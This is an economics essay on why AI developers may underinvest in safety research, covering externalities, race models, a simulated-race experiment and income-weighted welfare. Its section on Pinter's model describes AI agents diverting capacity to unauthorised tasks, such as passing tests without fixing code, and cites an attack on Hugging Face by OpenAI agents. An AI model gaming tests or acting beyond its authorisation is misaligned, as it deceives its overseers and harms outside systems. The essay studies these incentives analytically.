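| Social coefficient on *s* | Share of responsibility work's value the developer keeps | Best share of effort for *s* | Social value lost at the developer's 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 21% |

The developer does slightly too much responsibility work in the top row, because it keeps a larger share of the value from that work than from capability work, and far too little in the bottom row. It behaves the same way in all three cases, so someone who observes only the 1.5 percent can't tell which row is accurate.

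The example assumes that the values of the two kinds of work add up. But more capable systems may make safety work more valuable, in which case the best share of effort to devote to it would rise as capability grows.

### Why safety's benefits escape the developer

Much of the benefit of safety research goes to outsiders who are spared harm, and a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and has no insurance, its own expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, even if courts always award full damages. A project that removes the danger is worth $10 billion a year to society and no more than a tenth of that to the company. Insurance would narrow the gap only if the insurer could pay and charged more for riskier models.

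Harm to outsiders also lowers the social return to capability research. Suppose such harm reduces the social coefficient on *c* in the illustration from 10 to 6. The planner then raises the share for responsibility work from 20 to 41 percent. The developer doesn't bear the harm, so it keeps its division the same.

Responsibility for harm can also pass from a developer to its customers. Strauss and colleagues point out that when a developer sells other companies direct access to a model, those companies may not get many of the safeguards in the developer's own chatbot, and they become responsible for adding their own. There is little or no published research on how many do so, or how well.

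Rivals can copy safety knowledge. If ten equally large developers could all use a method that prevents accidents, the one that invents it would get about a tenth of the benefit to the industry but pay the whole cost. Keeping the method secret would preserve the inventor's competitive advantage but leave the other nine developers' customers exposed to accidents. Developers can also copy each other's capability research, so copying shifts effort toward capability work only if safety methods are easier to copy or companies face more pressure to publish them.

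Competition for customers can make capability research worth more to a company than to society, even before rivals respond. Suppose people pay $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $100 a month to them, and a rival releases one worth $102 at the same price. If they all switch, the rival gains $20 a month per customer, ignoring running costs, but the first company loses the same amount. The only new value is the extra $2 a month that each customer gets.

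A cautious company can lose customers in the same way. Ahmed and Jia give the example of Google, which lost an early lead when internal resistance over ethical concerns delayed its answer to ChatGPT. They also note that many companies cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs, which suggests that managers saw little commercial value in them.

### Forces that push the other way

Much of the value of capability research also goes to people other than the developer. A customer who pays $20 for a chatbot worth $100 to them gains $80. In the original illustration, if the developer kept only 10 percent of capability's value instead of 40 percent, it would put 20 percent of its effort into responsibility work, as the planner would. Showing that others receive much of the benefit of safety work is therefore not enough to show that companies neglect it, because others may receive just as large a share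 of the benefit of capability work.

This leakage is common in research. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites a 2013 estimate by Bloom and colleagues that innovations are worth about twice as much to society as to the innovators. This suggests that companies do too little research overall, but an average across innovations can't show how *k*<sub>c</sub> compares with *k*<sub>s</sub> in AI.

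Customers directly reward some responsibility work, such as research that makes chatbots invent fewer facts. According to Delaney and colleagues, a good safety record can also attract customers, and rules requiring companies to explain important AI decisions would reward research on how models make those decisions. These incentives are strongest for failures that buyers or regulators can see.

Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes to others. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers in 2025. But a lawsuit needs an identifiable victim, a provable cause and a defendant who can pay. Its effect on other companies may also be weak. Even after the lawsuits against Character.ai, Meta loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play.

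Recruitment may matter more than any of these, because skilled AI scientists are scarce and many of them care about how companies use their work. Ahmed and Jia found some evidence of this. They searched company websites for published responsible AI principles and found them at 125 firms. They compared adoption of these principles with the number of job advertisements for AI scientists with doctorates, controlling for firm size, revenue, research spending and industry.

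A one-unit increase in the logarithm of a firm's demand for AI scientists was associated with 22 percent higher odds of having principles. The link was similar for demand for specialists in deep learning, the scarcest skill at the time, but there was no clear link for demand for other AI scientists. Firms that wrote more papers with university researchers were also more likely to have principles. We would expect these patterns if scientists used their bargaining power, but they could also arise because firms that do more AI research are more aware of its dangers.

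The effect is modest even if it is causal. In a group where 5 percent of firms have principles, 22 percent higher odds would raise that share to about 6 percent. The regressions also use only 496 observations.

Publishing principles also takes little effort. Ahmed and Jia found that most of them cover the same few themes of privacy, transparency, fairness and bias, so a company could copy the text without changing its research. Employees do sometimes get a company to give up potential revenue. In October 2018, after staff had protested against an earlier military project, Google withdrew from consideration for a $10 billion Pentagon contract and cited its new AI principles.

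Small changes in such incentives could have a large effect on how a developer divides its effort. In the illustration, raising the developer's private coefficient on *s* from 0.5 to 1 would increase the share of its effort that goes to responsibility work from 1.5 to 5.9 percent.

### How competition can send research in the wrong direction

Governments often subsidise research because companies do too little of it. A general subsidy can correct the total amount of research without correcting how it is divided between technologies. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models this division with a fixed number of scientists who can improve either of two technologies. In the model, scientists work where profits are highest, so too many work on technologies that harm outsiders or that sellers can price far above their cost.

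Cancer research is one of his examples. American patents last for a fixed term, and trials of preventive treatments use up more of that term than trials of drugs for late-stage cancer, because they take longer. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to develop late-stage drugs, even where prevention would do more good.

Acemoglu's model also shows how a moderate harm can cause a large distortion. If markups are equal and only one technology harms outsiders, the planner's ratio of the harmful technology to the harmless one is the market's ratio multiplied by

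(1 − τ)<sup>σ/(1 − δσ)</sup>

Here τ is the harm as a share of what the technology adds to output, σ is how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ is how much a field's own progress makes further progress in it easier. Suppose τ is 0.2 and σ is 2. The planner wants 64 percent of the market's ratio if δ is 0, but only 41 percent if δ is 0.25, because profits attract scientists whose progress attracts more scientists.

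The distortion is much smaller when the technologies are poor substitutes. With σ at 0.5 and δ at 0, the planner's ratio is 89 percent of the market's. This could be the relevant case for AI if customers won't accept more capability in place of safety, or more safety in place of capability.

Acemoglu estimates substantial distortions in energy, health care and industrial automation, but doesn't estimate one for AI safety research. He trusts competing companies and scientists to experiment better than governments, and would correct only distortions that someone can measure. That test is hard to meet for AI, because the largest feared harms haven't happened and their likelihood and severity are in dispute.

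Hopenhayn and Squintani identify a different problem, which arises even when innovators receive the full social value of their discoveries. Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth 100 or one worth 60, and each has a 50 percent chance of solving the problem they choose. If both independently work on the same problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 75 percent.

- If they split up, the expected value is 50 + 30 = 80.
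- If both choose the better problem, the expected value is 75, or 37.5 each.

Suppose two researchers each choose between two problems, one more valuable than the other. A planner maximizing social value would assign one researcher to each problem, for an expected total of 80. But the researcher on the lesser problem expects 30 and can get 37.5 by switching. Of that 37.5, 12.5 comes at the expense of the other researcher, whose expected reward falls from 50 to 37.5. Both therefore choose the better problem, and the expected total falls to 75. Society loses 5 even though the total number of researchers is right. Patents can't help because the reward for solving each problem already equals its social value.

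The losses grow over time because a researcher who loses the race must spend effort switching to another problem. The planner also has less reason to hurry than individual researchers do, since a valuable problem left unsolved this year will usually still be valuable next year.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's argument about crowding concerns problems with high expected returns per researcher, so it doesn't by itself show that capability research is crowded and safety research neglected. A valuable but very difficult problem may attract too few people. Crowding can also happen within safety research. Interpretability may have too many researchers and the study of interactions between AI systems too few, in which case adding money to safety as a whole could make the crowding worse.

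Lemus and Bryan (2017) add that firms race to discover easy but less valuable inventions and pursue difficult ones when they can keep more of the value. For instance, a company might prefer to spend three years on a difficult safety problem but work first on an easy one because a rival would otherwise solve it next month.

This is hard to fix, because an efficient policy has to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't. A prize for the best safety paper of the year can only go to a paper that exists, but the most valuable project may be one that nobody tried. According to a version of the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2017), an economics blog, patents and prizes can leave society worse off than having no policy.

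These theories don't all predict the same distortion. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that their result may disappear in Lemus and Bryan's model, where researchers can switch projects without cost and don't duplicate each other's work. Large training runs are expensive to abandon and competing developers often work on similar problems, so Hopenhayn and Squintani's assumptions about switching costs and duplication seem more realistic for frontier AI.

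### Careers and credit in universities

University researchers earn little from selling their discoveries, so the gap between *k*<sub>c</sub> and *k*<sub>s</sub> affects them less directly. Their reward is largely credit, which helps them get jobs, grants and students. If some topics bring more credit per unit of social value than others, this distorts their choice of topic.

Researchers compete to publish first, much as firms race for a patent. The first group to publish a result gets most of the credit, and a group that finishes a month later gets much less, even if it did the same work. Researchers therefore have reason to crowd into problems likely to yield quick results. Replications and audits can be very useful to the public but earn less credit, which may help explain why so few safety papers contain an audit.

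Citations reward work that many other researchers can build on. They favour popular topics, because a paper in a large field has more potential readers. They don't always favour capability work, though. Safety articles in Georgetown's count had more citations on average than AI articles in general, so an ambitious student could now choose safety for career reasons alone. Much of what matters to people outside research, such as whether a hospital stops using a faulty system, earns no citations.

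Prestige can also favour one kind of AI. Acemoglu argues that many AI researchers most admire systems that match human performance, which encourages work on replacing people more than work on tools that help them. He puts more weight on distortions from markups and externalities than on prestige, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether enthusiasm for a topic is a fad or sound judgement.

Grants can counteract these incentives by paying for work that would otherwise earn little credit. Hopenhayn and Squintani count tenure among the subsidies for less profitable research, since a tenured professor can work on an unfashionable problem without risking their job. But grants can also make crowding worse if funders all follow the same trends.

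Differences in researchers' interests also help correct the division of effort, because some researchers will study a neglected topic whatever the rewards. Departments also specialise. Ahmed and Jia report that Harvard and the University of Washington rank 11th and 15th in conventional AI research but are among the top three in responsible AI research. This specialisation helps society if the departments choose topics that others neglect.

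### Market discipline and misaligned AI agents

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) uses a model of investment in AI capacity to show why a company's return can exceed society's even when misbehaving AI costs the company money. He examines how far markets can restrain unsafe AI, which some economists might expect them to do because an AI agent that wastes its owner's resources is bad for business. The model doesn't directly describe how researchers divide their time.

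Each firm owns some AI capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses part of it for productive work and diverts the rest to a task the owner didn't authorise, such as passing a software test without fixing the program. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity.

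Higher total diversion also raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Pinter cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a reminder that unauthorised actions can affect systems outside the firm.

When agents divert more capacity to the unauthorised task, people have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents some reason to return to it. The risk of a common loss weakens this effect, because the loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores on that task.

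A firm deciding whether to buy more capacity compares its cost with the extra profit, and takes wages and the common risk as given. A planner would also count what happens when all firms expand together. Pinter divides the gap between the planner's return and the firm's into three wedges:

- **Price:** expansion raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more.
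- **Incentive:** a higher risk of a common loss reduces the profits firms expect to keep, which again leads agents to divert more and lowers output.
- **Direct risk:** the additional diversion makes the common loss itself more likely.

Pinter proves that all three wedges are negative in a one-sector economy if agents divert some capacity and the risk feedback, Γ, is below 1. A small cut in capacity by all firms together would then make people better off. Γ is the further diversion that each unit of diversion causes by raising the common risk. If Γ is 0.5, an initial increase of 1 unit in diversion grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 units. If Γ is above 1, the conclusion reverses and a small expansion in capacity makes people better off.

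In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 but benefits society by only 0.141. Welfare is highest when capacity is about 14 percent below the market level. He chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not an estimate for the real economy.

The result also assumes that firms are identical and too small to affect wages or risk, that the supply of labour is fixed, and that returns to AI diminish. If firms hire workers before the agents divide the capacity, the price wedge disappears, but the other two can still make investment excessive. If a common loss reduced the agents' scores as much as it reduced profits, the incentive wedge would disappear, but the direct risk would remain.

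Adding a second sector can reverse the conclusion. Suppose customers want consumer devices and software together, and device makers expand their AI capacity. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so software agents return to useful work. Total diversion can fall, in which case the market had too little AI capacity in the device sector. A tax on all AI capacity could therefore discourage investment that makes the economy safer.

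To estimate the magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. The answers implied that agents would divert 1 to 7 percent of capacity and that the annual chance of a common loss would be 0.1 to 1.3 percent. The feedback from risk added almost nothing. These figures are weak evidence because they rest on language models' estimates for a hypothetical group of software firms.

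The extension closest to the division of research effort lets firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. More verification by all firms doesn't always help, because it raises useful output and wages, and higher wages make useful AI work less profitable. But when firms have made their own best choices, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification raises welfare, because diversion and risk fall while useful output does not.

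In this model, each firm pays for and benefits from its own checks. If rivals could copy a better verification method for free, firms would have less reason to develop one, and moving money towards that research could bring a larger gain.

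## How competition between developers changes the split

Developers can neglect safety research even if their rivals never react, but rivals do react. When one developer moves staff and chips from safety to capability, the others may follow to protect their own chances of leading. They can then all end up with less safety and the same chances as before.

### A race for a fixed prize

Suppose *n* firms race to build a new AI system. Each has one unit of effort and puts a share *x* into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its own *x* divided by the sum of everyone's. The winner collects the prize only if its system is safe, which happens with probability 1 − *x*.

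If the other firms' choices add up to *S*, a firm that chooses *x* can expect this fraction of the prize:

*x*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + *S*)

Raising *x* improves the firm's odds of winning but makes a win more likely to be worthless. The two effects balance when

(1 − 2*x*)(*x* + *S*) = *x*(1 − *x*)

In a symmetric equilibrium, all firms choose the same *x* and none can gain by changing it alone. *S* is then (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition simplifies to *n*(1 − 2*x*) = 1 − *x*, so

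*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1)

With two firms, each puts one third of its effort into speed, and the winner's system has a two in three chance of being safe. With four firms, each puts in three sevenths, and the chance falls to four in seven. As more firms join, the share of effort each puts into speed, *x*, approaches one half.

Two firms would both gain by slowing down together. If each cut *x* to 0.1, each would still win half the time, but the winner's system would be safe 90 percent of the time, so each would expect 45 percent of the prize. But one firm could then raise its *x* to 0.3, win 75 percent of the time and expect 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5 percent of the prize.

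This model's main omission is the value of earlier arrival. In the model, the prize is worth the same whenever it comes, so the firms would jointly do best by putting almost nothing into speed. Society might still want some speed, because delay also does harm. The model therefore shows why competition raises *x*, but not whether it raises *x* above the social optimum. It also leaves out the harm an unsafe winner does to everyone else.

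### Close rivals, hostility and information

The best-known model of this kind is in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each team has a capability between 0 and μ, and safety precautions slow it down. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that no disaster follows, and a disaster destroys the value of the technology for everyone.

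Teams also differ from ordinary firms in that they may care who wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth just under *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

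With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With the same lead, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if enmity is 1 and zero if enmity is 0.2. Adding teams makes the race riskier because a close finish becomes more likely. When every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, the average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

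Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that risk rises when teams know more about capabilities, including their own. Suppose there are two teams and μ is 2*e*. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, a small cut in safety improves its odds of winning too little to be worth it, so both choose full safety. If both teams know both capabilities, they cut safety whenever the race is close, and the average chance of disaster is about 42 percent.

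This result depends on the model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that later work found that revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds timing to the simple race model. Firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival.

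When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. This raises the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe once somebody reaches AGI. The same happens in the simple race, where two firms with half the pool each put a third of their resources into speed, and four firms with a quarter each put in three sevenths.

The model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

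Suppose four equally matched firms are racing for a prize of 100, and each would lose 50 in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 60 percent. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = −20. If one firm withdraws and the probability falls only to 58 percent, that firm's expected payoff is −0.58 × 50 = −29. Each firm therefore stays in the race, even though it would prefer that there were no race at all.

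Whether extra resources raise or lower the conditional risk also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the conditional risk, because the firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Past the critical size, more resources raise the conditional risk. A cap on compute could therefore make a race among many firms safer but a race between two firms more dangerous.

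Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can improve welfare in some circumstances:

- **Consolidation** leaves fewer firms to outpace. Dziuda suggests combining it with support for the remaining firms, so that they can afford both safety and new capability.
- **Resource regulation** helps if it matches the market, with limits where there are many firms and possibly subsidies where there are few.
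- **Commitment devices** let a firm promise credibly to go slower, and its competitors then slow down too.
- **Cautious public entry** means a government project that puts safety before speed. It could reach AGI more safely and encourage private firms to be more careful.

Consolidation has costs that a model of speed and safety can leave out, such as higher prices for customers. Entry by a public project also adds a competitor, so it helps only if the project's caution outweighs the added competitive pressure.

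### Adding firms that bring their own compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models market structure differently, with each new developer bringing its own chips. Each developer chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them.

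In this model, a developer accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by enough. A common rule that maximizes the developers' joint profit requires a reduction of only *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A competing developer requires

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of developers, π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. *N* multiplies *r* because each developer counts only 1/*N* of the hazard its speed adds. The other term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. With three developers and Gan's chosen values, the required reduction is about 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule.

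| | Compute used for capability research | Months until AI surpasses human scientists | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two competing developers | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four competing developers | 95% (the maximum) | 15 | 81% |

These figures describe a scenario. The 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three developers would choose 50 percent. The table therefore can't be evidence that competition caused the real allocation. The common rule isn't a social optimum, because it ignores benefits to customers and losses outside the industry.

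The importance of the prize also depends on the assumed danger. Gan removed the prize's reward for speed from the model, once before and once after making each developer count the full hazard of its own research. Averaged across the two cases, the prize accounted for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. When Gan lowered the risk under racing from 75 to 25 percent, the prize's share fell to 44 percent, and the hazard that developers leave uncounted became the larger cause.

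The table assumes that, at a given research share, the industry's total hazard does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as developers join, although total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms raise risk because they use the same resources less safely. A merged firm in that model would therefore keep the resources of both firms, whereas Gan's comparison removes one developer along with its chips.

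### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Jensen and colleagues study what happens when the price of compute changes. Their model is built around the safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe compared with an equally capable unsafe one. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance, which determines who wins, and safety. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

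*X*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × *p*<sup>−θ</sup>

*X*<sub>s</sub> is the compute spent on safety, and α is how well safety improves with compute. Performance, *p*, is proportional to the compute spent on performance raised to the power β. θ is how much harder safety gets as performance rises, so the safety tax is large when θ is high.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by 29 percent if θ is 2 and rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. Among identical developers, cheaper compute therefore makes disaster more likely when θ is above α/β and less likely when θ is below that ratio.

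Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that extra resources can either raise or lower risk. In their model the direction depends on the number of firms, while for Jensen and colleagues it depends on the technology. A government that wanted to subsidise or restrict chips on safety grounds would need to know about both.

Subsidies for one developer can also backfire. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can be careful. This does not hold if that developer wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A smaller subsidy may lead the rival to cut corners to keep up, for instance when the subsidy goes to the developer that fears disaster more. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values, rather than by proving them.

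### When rivals slow down together

In the models so far, developers choose once and can't respond to what their rivals do later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop capability at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

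Racing means going at full speed forever, and pacing means keeping level with safety. If both firms slow from 1 to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, which is more, because its rival keeps advancing. These two amounts set the boundaries:

- If the hazard from racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
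- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries and so favours pacing. Pacing can still fail if the firms are already far ahead of safety, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

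*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all, because every player would suffer the same loss and it therefore cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. The loss doesn't cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a leader can reduce the hazard immediately by slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman about whether information about rivals' progress makes a race safer. When firms see each other's progress only through product releases, one can secretly speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, pacing therefore survives only if this delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would help shorten it. In a race where teams choose only once, they can use information about rivals to judge when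 cutting safety would win. In a continuing race, they can also use it to catch anyone who breaks an agreement. The continuing race seems closer to frontier AI, where companies release new models every few months.

This model has only two firms, and they can't affect how fast safety advances. It is therefore about speed and doesn't explain how many researchers a company would assign to safety.

### What one developer can achieve alone

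In Gan's scenario, if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the scenario were accurate, restraint by a single developer would still considerably reduce the risk.

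Rivals' responses also depend on the size of the prize. If one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would have without winning it. If it is worth less, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result about commitments may therefore not hold in every market.

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

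The argument for this change is that a pause may achieve little if less careful rivals continue. But if every developer had the same policy, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when danger is greatest in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. A promise to slow down whenever rivals do would give those rivals a reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing with a promise of this kind, in which each firm paces until it sees the other stop pacing and then races.

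A rule that applied to every developer would remove the problem of going first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms can have selfish reasons to support such rules, because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh worry that firms could also have a selfish reason to support government intervention because it could protect established companies from competition.

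The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and covers safety controls and audits but not speed, so it is not a rule of this kind. In Gan's model, better safety work would lower risk, but developers would have just as much reason to race and would offset part of the improvement by going faster.

### An experiment with a simulated race

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked them to act as competing technology companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the sixth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance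 of ending after each round.

The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent made about as many unsafe choices as people facing 60 percent, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants.

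The clearest pattern in that analysis was that players imitated their opponents. When players were level with their opponent and had just played safe, their odds of choosing unsafe development were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When only the player's own last choice had been unsafe, those further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose unsafe development again. The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is therefore too strong.

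The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group of people who developed the technology without a rival. Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the game left out the shared harm that makes AI races worrying.

### When safety sells, and when there is little to win

Competition can also increase safety work. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. In their model, θ is then low or even negative, so developers face little conflict between safety and winning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, but argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes because they are under pressure to win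 the market in the short term.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) question whether winning the race would bring much advantage. They write mainly about the United States and China, but part of their argument applies to companies. They argue that AI development has no end point, users can switch easily between models, and knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. AI that improves itself could make a lead last longer, but Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up.

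In Gan's model, if the prize is 25 percent of the industry's value instead of 50, the three developers cut capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Leaks could help too. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. If findings take four months to leak, a head start is still worth competing for.

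However, developers respond to the prize they expect, even if it doesn't exist. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side treats the other's investment as proof that it must hurry. If they are right that the prize is small, developers may be giving up safety for a lead that won't last.

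## How unequal harms enter the calculation

The race models treat a catastrophe as a loss that everybody shares, but most harms fairness researchers study fall on particular people, such as a loan applicant whom a scoring system wrongly rejects. Whether the present division of effort looks optimal depends partly on how much the applicant's loss counts relative to somebody else's gain.

### Whose dollars count

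Economists usually measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get it. A sum of these amounts, like Pigou's total, gives more weight to what richer people want and so can undervalue fairness research. Someone on $20,000 a year might pay $200 to avoid a wrongful refusal, while someone on $80,000 might pay $1,000, even if the refusal hurts the poorer person more. Small groups also add little to the sum, so a gain of $1 each to 5 million users outweighs a loss of $2,000 each to 2,000 people.

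A separate problem arises when the people harmed are not the buyers. The bank buys the scoring system, so the rejected applicant's loss may never reduce the developer's sales. A survey of applicants could count such losses, but their answers would still depend on their incomes.

Spending can be a misleading measure of need in the same way. Silva and Oduro cite a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an American health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict how much patients' care would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

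### The compensation test

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes their compensation test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay the losers anything.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder can afford only one of two projects:

- A capability project improves an office assistant, which is worth $100 a year to each of 50,000 people on $80,000. The total gain is $5 million.
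- A fairness project corrects a lender's scoring system, which saves $100 a year for each of 10,000 people on $20,000. The total gain is $1 million.

Choosing the capability project over the fairness project passes the test because each office worker could pay $20, which would give every borrower the missing $100 and leave each worker $80 better off. The choice passes even if nobody collects the $20 and the borrowers never receive the $100.

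Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test can also give contradictory results. A change can pass, and then reversing it can pass too, because the change alters what people can afford to pay.

### Weighting gains and losses by income

Distributional weights count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. A common formula is

weight = (reference income / own income)<sup>ε</sup>

The exponent ε describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If ε is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If it is 1, a gain of 1 percent of income counts the same for everyone, and higher values give still more priority to the poor.

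With a reference income of $80,000 and an exponent of 1.5, a dollar to someone with an income of $80,000 has a weight of 1. A dollar to someone with an income of $20,000 has a weight of 4<sup>1.5</sup> = 8, so a $100 loss to that person counts as $800. The table applies different exponents to the two projects.

| Exponent | Weight at $20,000 | Fairness project | Capability project |
|---|---|---|---|
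| 0 | 1 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | $2 million | $5 million |
| 1 | 4 | $4 million | $5 million |
| 1.5 | 8 | $8 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 16 | $16 million | $5 million |

The ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.16. Two people who both want to favour the poor could therefore disagree about which project to fund. The reference income doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it multiplies both totals by the same number.

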